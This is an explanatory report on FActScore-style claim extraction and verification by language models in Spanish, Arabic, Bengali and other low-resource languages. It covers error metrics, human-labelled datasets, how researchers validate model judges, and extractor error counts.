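# How accurate language models are at extracting and verifying claims in low-resource languages

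## How does a claim-by-claim factuality score work, and what does it mean for its judges to be accurate?

Large language models tend to mix correct and incorrect statements in long answers. To measure how factual an answer is, researchers split it into short claims, check each claim against a reference such as Wikipedia, and report the share that the reference supports. Human checking is slow and expensive, at about four dollars per short biography according to *FActScore* (Min, Krishna and colleagues, 2023), so language models now do much of the work. One model, the extractor, splits the text into claims, and another, the verifier, labels each claim supported or unsupported.

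Min and colleagues built and tested their method in English. Others have since applied it to languages such as Arabic, Bengali and Swahili, some of which count as low-resource, meaning they have little digital text and labelled data. Errors can occur at every stage, and not all show in the final score.

### From a text to a score

Biographies became the standard test case because they consist mostly of specific, checkable statements and Wikipedia covers people fairly well. An invented biography might read, "Rahima Sarkar is a poet who was born in Khulna in 1951. She won the Meghna Prize in 1988 and taught botany in Sylhet."

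First, an extractor splits each sentence into claims. Min and colleagues used InstructGPT, a 2022 OpenAI model, and prompted it with worked examples followed by a single sentence. The first sentence about Sarkar yields three claims (she is a poet; she was born in Khulna; she was born in 1951) and the second yields four (she won the Meghna Prize; she won it in 1988; she taught botany; she taught in Sylhet). This step doesn't involve checking whether the claims are true, so a good extractor turns a false sentence into false claims. Whole sentences are too coarse to score because 40% of those in ChatGPT's biographies mixed supported and unsupported information.

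Claims may overlap, so a single mistake can count several times. In one worked example, a sentence about the astronaut Michael Collins becomes "Collins became an astronaut" followed by four progressively longer versions of the same statement. How finely to split a sentence is also partly subjective. The human editors who revised InstructGPT's claims split them further in 18% of cases and merged them in 34%.

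The next step is retrieval, because the knowledge source, English Wikipedia as of April 2023, is too long to give to the verifier whole. A search component splits the person's page into passages of up to 256 tokens (words or pieces of words) and picks the five that best match the claim. The verifier then receives those passages, the claim and the question "True or False?". Its label depends on which word it assigns the higher probability or, if a commercial model does not expose its probabilities, on which word appears in its answer.

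Suppose that Sarkar's page describes her as a poet from Khulna, says she was born in 1953 and won the Meghna Prize in 1988, and doesn't mention teaching. An error-free verifier accepts four of the seven claims. It rejects the birth year, which the page contradicts, and both teaching claims, which the page doesn't support. The score is 4/7, or 57%. If the search component misses the passage about the prize, a verifier that relies only on the retrieved passages will reject two more claims and the score will drop to 2/7, or 29%, although neither the biography nor the page has changed. In a sample of 30 wrong verdicts by ChatGPT, Min and colleagues traced 70% to this kind of failure, in which the retrieved passages held no direct evidence either way.

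In symbols, the score of one text y and the score of a model M are:

f(y) = (1 / |A(y)|) × Σ I[C supports a], summed over all claims a in A(y)

FActScore(M) = E[ f(M(x)) | M responds to x ]

A(y) is the list of claims from the text, C is the knowledge source, and I equals 1 if C supports the claim and 0 if it does not. E is the average over all prompts x except those the model declined to answer. The score measures only precision, so a model can raise it by writing less or declining more often. Min and colleagues therefore recommend reporting the number of claims and the refusal rate alongside it. Their human annotators also had a third label, "irrelevant", for claims that depend on an earlier false claim or stray from the topic. The published percentages can be reproduced only if these claims are counted in the denominator, where they lower the score as much as unsupported claims do.

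The formula assumes that nobody can reasonably dispute whether the source supports a claim, that all claims matter equally, and that the source does not contradict itself. These assumptions do not always hold. When two fact-checkers labelled the same biographies, they agreed on 88% to 96% of claims, depending on which model had written the text, and about 70% of their disagreements concerned debatable claims. *An Analysis of Multilingual FActScore* (Vu, Krumdick and colleagues, 2024), a study with native-speaker labels in Spanish, Arabic and Bengali, describes an Arabic Wikipedia page with conflicting counts of Lionel Messi's Ballon d'Or awards.

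Later work keeps FActScore's structure but changes its components. *OpenFActScore* (2025), an open-source version, calls the two steps Atomic Fact Generation and Atomic Fact Validation. "Atomic fact" is the usual term in this literature for what this report calls a claim, although an atomic fact may well be false. *Multi-FAct* (Shafayat, Kim and colleagues, 2024) translates the text into English before running the remaining steps, while Vu and colleagues also run every step in the original language. They include the extractor, the source and the verifier in the formula as variables. A FActScore is hard to interpret unless all three are named, since replacing any of them can change the score.

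### Support by a source and truth in the world

Min and colleagues defined the score relative to a source because sources conflict, and they held that a statement's truthfulness should depend on a source the reader trusts. They instructed annotators to set aside their own knowledge and mark anything missing from Wikipedia as not supported.

Suppose that Sarkar did teach botany in Sylhet and that a local newspaper reported it. Both teaching claims are then true, but "unsupported" is still the correct label for them when the knowledge source is her Wikipedia page. A verifier that accepts them because of something in its training data makes two errors when judged against that page and none when judged against the facts. Adding the newspaper report to the knowledge source raises the biography's correct score from 57% to 86%.

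Vu and colleagues found real cases of this. One Spanish claim was that the novelist V. S. Naipaul had been criticized for his often pessimistic vision. The Spanish page supplied to the verifier didn't mention this, so the native annotator chose "unsupported". Gemini Pro 1.0, a Google model, chose "supported", and the English Wikipedia confirms the claim. Vu and colleagues classify such verdicts as unfaithful to the context but factually correct.

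A source can also support a claim that is false. English Wikipedia's article on Gerhard Fischer has the word "inventor" in its title, and he is widely known as the inventor of the metal detector, but Min and colleagues point out that he commercialised the device and did not invent it. A verifier that accepts "Gerhard Fischer is an inventor" agrees with its source but may still be wrong about the history.

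Researchers call a claim's support by a given document faithfulness, whether or not the claim is true. How far faithfulness and truth diverge depends on how much the source covers. Min and colleagues took 30 claims that ChatGPT made about little-known people and that English Wikipedia did not support. They searched the whole web and found support for three. The sample is small and English Wikipedia is unusually comprehensive, so the result may not hold for languages whose pages are short. To interpret an accuracy figure, readers need to know whether the human labels measure faithfulness or truth.

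### Measuring the verifier

Suppose the biography has one more sentence, which adds three claims for a total of ten. The table compares a human's labels, based only on Sarkar's page, with those of two invented verifiers.

| Claim | Human | Verifier A | Verifier B |
|---|---|---|---|
| She is a poet | supported | supported | supported |
| She was born in Khulna | supported | supported | supported |
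| She was born in 1951 | unsupported | unsupported | unsupported |
| She won the Meghna Prize | supported | unsupported (error) | unsupported (error) |
| She won it in 1988 | supported | unsupported (error) | unsupported (error) |
| She taught botany | unsupported | supported (error) | unsupported |
| She taught in Sylhet | unsupported | supported (error) | unsupported |
| She writes in Bengali | supported | supported | supported |
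| She has published nine collections | supported | supported | supported |
| She died in 2019 | unsupported | unsupported | unsupported |

Verifier A misjudges four of the ten claims, but its score of 60% is correct because it accepts six claims, as many as the human does. Its two false rejections (claims that the human calls supported and the verifier calls unsupported) cancel out its two false acceptances (the reverse mistake). Verifier B makes only two mistakes, but both are false rejections, so its score of 40% is 20 points too low.

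| Measure | Meaning | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Share of claims on which verifier and human agree | 60% | 80% |
| False rejection rate | False rejections as a share of supported claims | 33% | 33% |
| False acceptance rate | False acceptances as a share of unsupported claims | 50% | 0% |
| Balanced accuracy | Mean of the accuracy on supported claims and the accuracy on unsupported claims | 58% | 83% |
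| Cohen's kappa | Agreement beyond what chance would give | 0.17 | 0.62 |
| Signed error | Automatic score minus human score | 0 | −20 points |

For any text, the signed error equals the number of false acceptances minus the number of false rejections, divided by the number of claims. It is positive when the judge is too lenient and negative when the judge is too harsh. A judge that makes many mistakes can still have a signed error of zero if it makes as many false acceptances as false rejections.

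Plain accuracy has a different weakness, which is that a program can score well by always giving the most common label. If humans label 90 of 100 claims supported, a program that labels every claim supported is 90% accurate. Its balanced accuracy is only 50%, the average of 100% on supported claims and 0% on unsupported ones, and its kappa is zero. Kappa is (p − e) / (1 − e), where p is the observed agreement and e is the agreement expected if the two judges labelled at random but kept their own overall proportions. Verifier A and the human each call 60% of claims supported, so e is 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52, and their observed agreement of 60% is only 8 points higher. Some papers multiply kappa by 100. Vu and colleagues do this, and they interpret values from 61 to 81 as substantial agreement and higher values as almost perfect.

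The cancellation in the ten-claim example also happens with real models. On biographies by InstructGPT, labelling claims at random missed the human score by only 7.5 points, because the human score, 42.5%, was close to one half. Min and colleagues' comparison of two verifiers on ChatGPT's biographies is a clearer example. One verifier was ChatGPT itself. The other paired a small open model, Inst-LLaMA, with a statistical check on how well the claim's wording fits the source, and accepted a claim only if both did. ChatGPT was clearly better at picking out unsupported claims, with an F1 (a combined measure of how many unsupported claims it caught and how many of the claims it flagged were in fact unsupported) of 80.2 against 70.5. But its overall score was 6.8 points off the human score, mostly because it accepted unsupported claims, while the weaker verifier's score was within 0.4 points.

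The same Inst-LLaMA pairing did worse on biographies by PerplexityAI, a search-based system, where its overall score was 9.9 points too low. *FActScore* reports an error rate of under 2% in its abstract, but this is also a difference between two overall scores, and only the best-suited verifier for each set of texts achieves it. That verifier may still mislabel more than two claims in a hundred. A small difference in overall scores may be enough for ranking a few English chatbots, but using the labels to find and correct false statements requires accurate verdicts on single claims. Comparing languages is safe only if the signed error stays the same from one language to the next.

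Papers report these quantities differently. Min and colleagues give the size of the error and mark its direction only when the error exceeds five points. Shafayat and colleagues subtract the automatic score from the human one, so a positive number in their tables means the automatic score was lower. Vu and colleagues report false rejections as a share of all claims, which gives a lower figure than a share of supported claims would.

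None of these measures fits the extractor, because a sentence has no single correct list of claims. Researchers instead count its errors by hand, such as dropped details or invented statements. These errors also affect the score, because they change which claims the verifier checks and the total number of claims the score is divided by.

### Which languages count as low-resource

Most authors who draw this line with any precision rely on *The State and Fate of Linguistic Diversity and Inclusion* by Joshi, Santy and colleagues (2020). They sorted about 2,500 languages into six classes by how much labelled and unlabelled data each language has. They counted the labelled datasets listed in two large catalogues and used the number of Wikipedia pages as a proxy for the amount of unlabelled text.

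| Class | Name | Data | Share of languages | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Left-Behinds | Virtually none | 88.17% | Dahalo, Warlpiri |
| 1 | Scraping-Bys | Some text, almost no labels | 8.93% | Bhojpuri, Cherokee |
| 2 | Hopefuls | A small set of labelled datasets | 0.76% | Zulu, Swahili |
| 3 | Rising Stars | Much text, too few labels | 1.13% | Bengali, Indonesian |
| 4 | Underdogs | Very much text, fewer labels than class 5 | 0.72% | Russian, Korean |
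| 5 | Winners | Plenty of both | 0.28% | English, Spanish |

Whether Bengali counts as low-resource depends on the definition. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), a survey of 33 papers that use language models as judges, treats classes 0 to 3 as low-resource, which includes Bengali in class 3. The survey also tries a stricter cutoff that excludes class 3, on the grounds that language models already support those languages substantially. This reduces the number of papers with at least one low-resource language from 19 to 13. *Structural Silence* (2026) describes Bengali's position as intermediate, with some research on tasks like translation and very little in technical fields.

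Vu and colleagues use their own three-level scale, on which Bengali is the only low-resource language, Arabic and Hindi are medium, and Spanish and Vietnamese are high. Shafayat and colleagues also use high, medium and low levels, so the same word can cover different sets of languages in two papers on the same method. The 2026 survey concedes that Joshi's classes are dated, because they predate today's language models and rest on dataset counts that have since changed.

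The broad definition of low-resource covers four classes of languages, and Bengali, which has a strong presence on the web, is in the best supplied of them. The other three, classes 0 to 2, hold nearly 98% of the languages that Joshi and colleagues counted. How well a verifier performs in Bengali is therefore weak evidence of how well it would perform in Zulu, and weaker still for Warlpiri.

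## What human-labelled data exist for checking the judges outside English?

To measure a verifier's errors in Bengali or Zulu, researchers need claims in that language that people have checked against a known source. Such data are scarce. When Vu and colleagues began their audit, the only labelled claims they knew of for FActScore were the English ones from Min and colleagues. They made two new sets, one by translating the English claims and one by paying native speakers to judge new text.

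### Labels carried over from English

Min and colleagues published a set of biographies split into claims, with a human verdict on each claim. Vu and colleagues used Google Translate to translate all the claims and the English knowledge source into eight languages (French, Spanish, Chinese, Russian, Vietnamese, Arabic, Hindi and Bengali), and kept the original verdicts. Translated labels cost almost nothing to produce, and every language gets the same claims. If a verifier does worse in Bengali than in French, it can't be because the Bengali biographies were about more obscure people.

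However, the translation could be the reason. Suppose the source supports the English claim "Rahima Sarkar won the Meghna Prize", but the Bengali translation reads "Rahima Sarkar awarded the Meghna Prize". The label is still "supported", although the source no longer supports the claim, so a verifier's correct rejection counts as a false one. Translation might also make the task easier. The same program translates both the claim and the source, so it may render an unusual name identically in both, which makes the words easier to match than in texts people wrote independently.

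Vu and colleagues were most worried about this in low-resource languages, where reliable labels are also hardest to get. If accuracy on translated claims is lower in Bengali than in French, the gap can reflect both the verifier's mistakes and the translator's, and we can't separate them using the labels alone.

Even in a perfect translation, the biographies would cover people chosen for an English study, and the source would be as detailed as English Wikipedia. Someone who uses a chatbot in Bengali may ask about a local poet whose Bengali page is much shorter. Translated text also differs in wording from text written in the language. In *MEMERAG*, Cruz Blandón, Talur and colleagues (2025) cite research on "translationese", the tendency of translations to have simpler syntax and vocabulary. They still see a use for translated benchmarks, because parallel items allow direct comparisons between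 languages, but they want native data alongside them.

In the audit itself, Vu and colleagues used the translated set for supporting tasks: training an extractor, testing search components and comparing small open models. They treated GPT-3.5's verdicts as the correct answers in the comparison, so its results measure agreement with another model.

### Native labels in Spanish, Arabic and Bengali

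The audit's main evidence comes from text that models wrote directly in the three languages. For each language, Vu and colleagues picked biography subjects from several parts of the world and five levels of fame, measured by Wikipedia page views. They first tried the models that Min and colleagues had used, but these couldn't write acceptable biographies, particularly in Bengali, so they switched to a January 2024 version of GPT-4 and Gemini Pro 1.0. Each model wrote 100 biographies per language, 600 in total, and GPT-4 split them into claims.

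Two native speakers per language then judged the claims. The six annotators were crowdworkers from three countries, paid $15 to $25 an hour depending on where they lived. They took a qualification test and an hour of training, and followed the guidelines from the English study. Their agreement, as kappa times 100, was 79.8 in Spanish, 73.1 in Arabic and 80.2 in Bengali. All three values are substantial on the scale Vu and colleagues use, and the Bengali labels look no noisier than the Spanish ones.

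The labels contain mistakes. One claim in Spanish was that the Turkish footballer Tekke moved to European football in 2006. The annotator marked it unsupported, although according to his Wikipedia page he signed for Zenit Saint Petersburg in July of that year. Gemini Pro accepted the claim, so it is marked wrong when scored against the human label. Other claims are matters of opinion, such as whether a musician is one of the most prominent trumpeters of his generation. A perfect verifier would therefore score somewhat below 100% on these data.

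The table gives the human results. "One page" means annotators checked claims against the person's own page in that language's Wikipedia, and "whole Wikipedia" means they could use any page in that Wikipedia.

| Language | Writer | Biographies scored | Claims per biography | FActScore, one page | FActScore, whole Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | Gemini Pro 1.0 | 62 | 79.4 | 67.20 | 70.77 |
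| Spanish | GPT-4 | 72 | 81.4 | 82.86 | 86.83 |
| Arabic | Gemini Pro 1.0 | 61 | 70.9 | 59.27 | 61.81 |
| Arabic | GPT-4 | 63 | 61.8 | 74.34 | 78.10 |
| Bengali | Gemini Pro 1.0 | 60 | 58.9 | 58.77 | 60.55 |
| Bengali | GPT-4 | 68 | 46.4 | 71.95 | 74.48 |

GPT-4 scored about 15 points higher than Gemini in each language, and both models did best in Spanish. Access to all of Wikipedia raised every score, by three points on average.

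Only 386 of the 600 biographies received a score. The rest were refusals or texts that Vu and colleagues classed as irrelevant. GPT-4 declined 27 times and wrote one irrelevant biography in Spanish, but declined three times and wrote 29 irrelevant ones in Bengali. Gemini's irrelevant biographies rose from 27 in Spanish to 40 in Bengali. The human FActScores average only the scored biographies, so they understate how much worse both models were in Bengali.

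The number of claims also fell, from 81.4 per scored biography in Spanish to 46.4 in Bengali for GPT-4, a drop of 43%. Gemini's count fell by 26%. GPT-4's FActScore dropped by only 11 points because the metric measures precision, not the number of claims. Multiplying the averages gives roughly 67 supported claims per biography in Spanish and 33 in Bengali, about half as many. Part of the drop could come from how the text was split into claims, since an extractor that leaves Bengali sentences in larger pieces will return fewer claims from the same amount of text. The human scores also depend on GPT-4's extraction, because people judged only the claims it extracted.

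The averages imply about 25,700 labelled claims, of which about 6,700 are in Bengali. The Bengali claims come from only 128 biographies, and claims from the same biography tend to get the same label. For example, if the Wikipedia page is nearly empty, most of them will be unsupported. They therefore provide less evidence than 6,700 independent claims would. The data also don't cover other kinds of text, such as medical advice or news.

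Vu and colleagues labelled a second, smaller set of 32 biographies per language, covering local and international figures, both well known and obscure. "Local" meant Spain or South America for Spanish, the Arab world for Arabic and the Indic region for Bengali. People of medium fame could be classed as either well known or obscure. Annotators judged the claims in these biographies against the native Wikipedia, the English Wikipedia and the whole internet, and the internet verdicts served as the correct answers. Researchers can compare the verdicts on a claim to tell whether a verifier misread its source or the source lacked the information.

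Anyone who wants to test a newer verifier on these labels has to request the biographies from Vu and colleagues, because the texts contain false statements about real people. They attribute the small number of languages to limited funding and the high cost of annotation, and advise caution in applying the results to other languages.

### Native labels for sentences and summaries

In two other datasets, native speakers judged whether a given document supports a piece of text. Both datasets measure faithfulness for units of text larger than a claim.

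MEMERAG covers English, German, Spanish, French and Hindi. It tests retrieval-augmented generation, in which a model answers a question from documents found by a search component. The questions come from MIRACL, an existing collection whose contributors wrote them in their own languages. Cruz Blandón and colleagues paired each question with five Wikipedia passages and had five models answer, including GPT-4o mini, Claude 3 Sonnet and Llama 3 70B. They kept 250 answers per language, which contain 2,322 sentences in total, 351 of them in Hindi.

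Native speakers from a professional vendor used a flow chart to label each sentence "supported", "not supported" or "challenging to determine". They also chose one of ten more detailed labels, such as "contradiction" or "adds new information". To help the annotators agree with one another, Cruz Blandón and colleagues had Llama 3 70B highlight sentences in the passages that might support the answer. The highlighting could also have steered the annotators towards the evidence that a language model would select.

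Agreement was high, with Fleiss' kappa (a version of kappa for more than two annotators) ranging from 0.70 in Hindi to 0.88 in French. But only ten of the 250 answers in each language had three annotators, and the rest had one each. Hindi answers averaged 1.4 sentences, so the 0.70 is based on about 14 sentences, and changing a single verdict could move it noticeably.

The detailed labels are harder to compare across languages. Annotators marked 41.2% of English sentences as logical conclusions from the source, but 5.7% of Hindi ones. They put 27.4% of Hindi sentences in a catch-all category for supported statements, compared with 0.4% of French ones. Gaps this large suggest that the teams used the categories differently, though the answers themselves may also differ. The overall share of supported sentences looks more stable, at 65.2% in English and 73.8% in Hindi.

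MEMERAG is useful for testing a verifier's reading comprehension because each question comes with at least one relevant passage. For the same reason, it is a poor guide to performance when the source contains little relevant information. Cruz Blandón and colleagues acknowledge that faithfulness labels should ideally apply to atomic facts and that researchers usually label whole sentences because of the cost. If a sentence mixes correct and invented details, a verifier can match its "not supported" label by mistakenly rejecting a correct detail.

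The mFACE dataset has by far the widest language coverage. Aharoni, Narayan and colleagues collected judgements for *Multilingual Summarization with Factual Consistency Evaluation* (2022) on summaries of BBC news articles in 45 languages, counting Chinese and Serbian twice because each has two scripts. Ten of the languages are African: Amharic, Hausa, Igbo, Kirundi, Oromo, Pidgin, Somali, Swahili, Tigrinya and Yoruba.

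Aharoni and colleagues sampled 100 articles in each language and showed raters the BBC's own summaries and those of several versions of mT5, a multilingual model from Google. There were 31,499 pairs of articles and summaries. For each pair, three raters answered yes or no to whether all the information in the summary was attributable to the article. The 388 raters were native speakers who also knew English, since the instructions were in English. They had to score at least 85% on a 25-question test, and they received feedback in two pilot rounds. Aharoni and colleagues describe agreement between the raters as high but give no coefficient in the main text.

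The best mT5 version produced fully attributable summaries 52% of the time, with much lower rates in some languages, such as Hausa and Yoruba. The BBC's own summaries were fully attributable 31% of the time. They are the opening sentences of the articles and often include details that the rest of the article doesn't repeat, so many of the ones rated not fully attributable were presumably accurate.

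A yes-or-no label on a whole summary can only partly test a claim-by-claim verifier. If raters answer "yes", every claim in the summary should be supported, so rejecting any of them is an error. If they answer "no", at least one claim is unsupported, but the label doesn't show which. A verifier that accepts every claim in that summary is wrong, but one that rejects a single claim may have rejected the wrong one. The summaries also predate today's chatbots, and the errors of a 2022 summarisation model may be easier or harder to spot than those of a current one.

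### How researchers validate judges in other languages

Because there are so few labelled datasets, a researcher who wants to use a model as a judge in Nepali or Yoruba usually has to collect new labels or go without. To see what researchers do in practice, Doğruöz, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges and Recommendations for LLMs-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings and Low-Resource Languages*, searched the titles and abstracts in the ACL Anthology, the main archive of computational linguistics, as of November 2025. They found 650 papers on language models as judges, of which only 49 also mentioned low-resource or multilingual settings. They read those 49 and removed the ones that didn't use a model to evaluate text, which left 33.

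Nineteen papers include a low-resource language, but in only eight of them are at least half of the languages low-resource. Six of those eight deal mainly with South Asian languages, and the other two with Yoruba and Romanian. Maasai, Swahili and Yoruba are the only sub-Saharan African languages in the survey, and no Indigenous American or Pacific Island language appears.

In the survey's paper-by-paper table, 23 papers compared the judge with human verdicts or with a benchmark's gold labels (its established answers). Of the other ten, three tested only whether the judge was consistent with itself, and the table marks the judge as not validated in the remaining seven.

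Doğruöz and colleagues conclude that researchers still validate judges mostly in English alone. In one of their examples, Mendonca and colleagues (2024) built a judge of dialogue quality for English, French, German, Italian and Chinese, but compared it with human ratings only in English, where a labelled benchmark already existed. In another, Boughorbel and Hawasly (2023) translated an English test into Arabic and relied on GPT-4's agreement with people on the English original, which was about 85%. Both teams had evidence only for English, where the judge was least in doubt, and assumed that it carried over to the other languages.

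However, the table doesn't support the word "mostly". Of the 23 papers with a human or gold check, 15 ran it in every language they used, three ran it in some of their languages, and two ran it only in English. The remaining three gave a combined figure without naming the languages. Even among the 19 papers that included a low-resource language, ten validated the judge in all their languages.

The more serious problem is that some papers skip validation in the languages where it matters most. Duwal and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4o as the only judge of Nepali text, citing earlier work on how many languages such models handle as justification. Thakur and colleagues (2025) used a judge in 18 languages, including Telugu, Swahili and Yoruba, and treated its preferences as correct. Okewunmi and colleagues (2025) had three models grade answers in Yoruba without asking a Yoruba speaker to check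 the grades.

Most of the validated papers also concern other tasks, such as grading translations or ranking chatbot answers. None of the 33 tests a verifier on individual claims. MEMERAG comes closest, but the survey counts it as having no low-resource language because Hindi is in Joshi's class 4. The audit by Vu and colleagues isn't among the 33, although it is in the same archive. Its title and abstract mention language models and low-resource languages but contain none of the survey's search terms for judging. Other relevant work could be missing for the same reason, and Doğruöz and colleagues say they aimed for a representative picture rather than a complete list.

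A separate search for claim-level labels made by native speakers and published in 2025 or 2026 found none in any African, Indigenous American or Pacific language, though unpublished or obscure datasets may exist. The closest substitute for Hausa, Igbo and Yoruba is mFACE, which has a single verdict per summary. Neither mFACE nor the other datasets described here have labels for Quechua or Samoan.

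## How well do models extract claims from text in low-resource languages?

The audit by Vu and colleagues includes the most direct test of claim extraction outside English. They sampled sentences from the Spanish, Arabic and Bengali biographies, gave them to three extractors, and counted the errors in the resulting claims. Two extractors were January 2024 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, prompted with a few worked examples. The third was Gemma 7B, a small open model from Google that Vu and colleagues had trained for the task.

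### Six kinds of error and their effect on the score

Min and colleagues had looked only at whether claims in English needed splitting or merging. Vu and colleagues expected more kinds of failure in other languages and counted six. The table applies these six to the invented biography of Rahima Sarkar, which scores 4/7, or 57%, when the extractor makes no errors. Each row changes one thing in the extraction and assumes that the verifier correctly judges any claim it can understand.

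| Error | Meaning | Example | New score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Needs splitting | One claim holds several pieces of information | "She was born in Khulna in 1951" replaces two claims | 3/6 = 50% |
| Needs merging | A fragment is too vague to check | "She won" appears as an extra claim | 5/8 = 63% if accepted, 4/8 = 50% if rejected |
| Not grounded | The claim changes what the text states | "She was born in Dhaka" replaces the claim about Khulna | 3/7 = 43% |
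| Duplicated | Two claims give the same information | "She works as a poet" joins "She is a poet" | 5/8 = 63% |
| Missing information | A detail of the text appears in no claim | No claim mentions Khulna | 3/6 = 50% |
| Linguistic error | The grammar, spelling or coherence is faulty | "She Khulna born was in" replaces the claim about Khulna | 4/7 = 57% if understood, 3/7 = 43% if not |

Several of these errors can raise or lower the score. In the first row, Sarkar's page contradicts the birth year, so the verifier has to reject the whole claim and the biography gets no credit for Khulna. If the extractor instead leaves "She taught botany in Sylhet" unsplit, two unsupported claims become one and the score rises to 4/6, or 67%. Omitting the false birth year has the same effect, while duplicating it lowers the score to 50%.

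A claim that isn't grounded in the text usually lowers the score, because an invented detail is unlikely to match the source. But if the extractor writes 1953, the correct year, where the biography has 1951, the verifier accepts the claim and the score rises to 5/7, or 71%, even though the biography is still wrong. *DecMetrics* (2025), a paper on scoring claim extraction, gives a similar example with an altered date of birth.

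Metropolitansky and Larson (2025) argue in *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* that splitting statements into smaller claims has no clear endpoint. Someone could split a statement that California and New York banned plastic bags into one claim per state, then keep going until they reach "California exists". They therefore judge extractors on other criteria, such as whether the claims follow from the text and cover everything in it that can be checked.

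An extractor may extract more claims from the same sentence in one language than in another, which matters when comparing languages. In a pilot, Vu and colleagues gave GPT-4 the sentence "He then moved to Olympique Alès in 2003 and Stade Brestois in 2004." It extracted seven claims from the English sentence, six from a Spanish translation and four from an Arabic one. The additional English claims were that each club is a team and that the moves came in consecutive years.

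Suppose the source puts the second move in 2005 and supports everything else. The sentence then scores 5/7 (71%) in English, 5/6 (83%) in Spanish and 3/4 (75%) in Arabic, although the text is the same and the verifier makes no mistakes. This is only one sentence, but it shows that scores can differ between languages even when no claim is extracted incorrectly.

### Results in Spanish, Arabic and Bengali

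The full test used 192 sentences in Spanish, 180 in Arabic and 175 in Bengali.

| Language | Extractor | Needs merging | Needs splitting | Not grounded | Duplicated | Missing information | Linguistic error | Errors per sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | GPT-3.5 | 1 | 24 | 0 | 9 | 14 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Spanish | Trained Gemma | 0 | 35 | 0 | 0 | 14 | 0 | 0.26 |
| Spanish | GPT-4 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 3 | 9 | 0 | 0.08 |
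| Arabic | GPT-3.5 | 1 | 22 | 10 | 2 | 13 | 3 | 0.28 |
| Arabic | Trained Gemma | 0 | 20 | 10 | 0 | 14 | 2 | 0.26 |
| Arabic | GPT-4 | 3 | 0 | 5 | 0 | 8 | 0 | 0.09 |
| Bengali | GPT-3.5 | 3 | 36 | 19 | 12 | 24 | 8 | 0.58 |
| Bengali | Trained Gemma | 2 | 22 | 5 | 2 | 7 | 1 | 0.22 |
| Bengali | GPT-4 | 2 | 9 | 3 | 2 | 8 | 0 | 0.14 |

GPT-4 made the fewest errors in every language, and both GPT models did worst in Bengali. GPT-3.5 made about twice as many errors per sentence in Bengali as in Arabic, a difference too large to attribute to chance. The evidence that GPT-4 does worse in Bengali is weaker, since the difference between its 15 errors in Spanish and 24 in Bengali could be due to chance.

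Seven of GPT-4's nine additional errors in Bengali were claims that needed splitting, the category most open to dispute. Without that category, GPT-4's error rate is 0.07 in Spanish and 0.09 in both Arabic and Bengali. GPT-3.5's rate still rises from 0.13 in Spanish to 0.38 in Bengali, so its worse performance in Bengali doesn't depend on judgments about how finely to split sentences.

None of the extractors produced an ungrounded claim in Spanish, but all three did in Arabic and Bengali. Such claims usually fail verification, so they would tend to make Arabic and Bengali scores too low relative to Spanish ones. GPT-4 and Gemma both made more of these errors in Arabic than in Bengali, so the problem doesn't simply grow as resources shrink. One possible cause is trouble with names, since Arabic and Bengali both use non-Latin scripts, but the counts aren't enough to confirm this.

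Vu and colleagues trained Gemma on 42,000 pairs from their machine-translated version of the English data, each containing a sentence and its list of claims. In the pilot, the untrained Gemma had returned the same incomplete claim, "moved to Olympic", four times for the Arabic sentence about the two clubs. After training, it returned four different claims that covered both moves and both years.

In the full test, Gemma made fewer than half as many errors per sentence in Bengali as GPT-3.5, which suggests that training on translated text can help a small model with text written directly in the language. Vu and colleagues suggest that training may also have kept Gemma's performance steady across languages. Its error rate was lower in Bengali than in Spanish, but only because 35 of its Spanish claims needed splitting. Excluding errors of that type, its rate is 0.07 in Spanish, 0.14 in Arabic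 and 0.10 in Bengali, where it nearly matched GPT-4, with 17 errors against 15. Vu and colleagues didn't run the untrained Gemma on the full test, so we don't know how much training helped.

The test covers only one low-resource language and has no English sentences for comparison. It counts errors per sentence, so a language with longer sentences could look worse even if the extractor handled each claim equally well. Vu and colleagues report no agreement figure for the error counts. All three extractors are old, so the results don't show how current models perform.

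Vu and colleagues didn't measure how much these errors changed the final scores either. To compare verifiers, they gave each one the same claims, extracted by GPT-4, so that every score had the same denominator. The possible effect can be roughly estimated. If each sentence yields three claims, GPT-4 made about three errors per 100 claims in Spanish and five in Bengali, while GPT-3.5 made about eight in Spanish and 19 in Bengali. Most errors affect about one claim, so GPT-4's errors would shift the Bengali score by around five points if they all raised it or all lowered it. Some would cancel out, so the real effect is probably smaller. If GPT-3.5 extracted the claims, its errors could shift the scores enough to affect a comparison between Spanish and Bengali.

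The counts also help explain why GPT-4's biographies contained 43% fewer claims in Bengali than in Spanish. When extracting claims from 175 Bengali sentences, GPT-4 left nine claims unsplit and dropped information eight times, which would account for a loss of only a few percent. So the Bengali biographies were probably shorter or less detailed. Coarser splitting may still have contributed, because these definitions don't count a coarsely split list, like the four Arabic claims in the pilot, as containing errors.

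### Tests with newer models

A search for tests from 2025 and 2026 found none in which a newer model extracted claims from text in a low-resource language and wrote them in that language for native speakers to check. Song, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran the closest test, using GPT-5.1, in *Cross-lingual Biography Enrichment via Claim Extraction and Alignment*. It includes Azerbaijani, which they describe as a lower-resource language, but the model wrote all its claims in English.

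Song and colleagues took sentences from Wikipedia biographies of women, 300 in English and 100 each in French, Chinese and Azerbaijani. GPT-5.1 extracted claims using adapted versions of five published methods, including FActScore's and Claimify (Metropolitansky and Larson). For each sentence, three annotators wrote their own lists of claims, and the study scored the model's list against the human list it matched best. The table gives F1 scores, which combine the share of the model's claims that match the human's with the share of the human's claims that the model found. A claim with a missing or extra detail doesn't count as a match. The last row shows how well the annotators' lists matched one another.

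| Extraction method | English | French | Chinese | Azerbaijani |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FActScore | 27.8 | 35.2 | 26.3 | 39.5 |
| VeriScore | 46.9 | 52.9 | 42.9 | 55.1 |
| DnDScore | 11.6 | 16.1 | 16.0 | 22.9 |
| FactCheck-GPT | 43.7 | 49.9 | 49.8 | 44.4 |
| Claimify | 72.4 | 73.6 | 71.9 | 66.8 |
| Human annotators | 80.3 | 85.7 | 81.9 | 73.9 |

With Claimify, the best method, GPT-5.1 scored five to seven points lower in Azerbaijani than in the other three languages. But with three of the other methods, Azerbaijani had the highest score of the four languages. The choice of method affected the score far more than the language did. In English, replacing FActScore's method with Claimify raised the score by 45 points.

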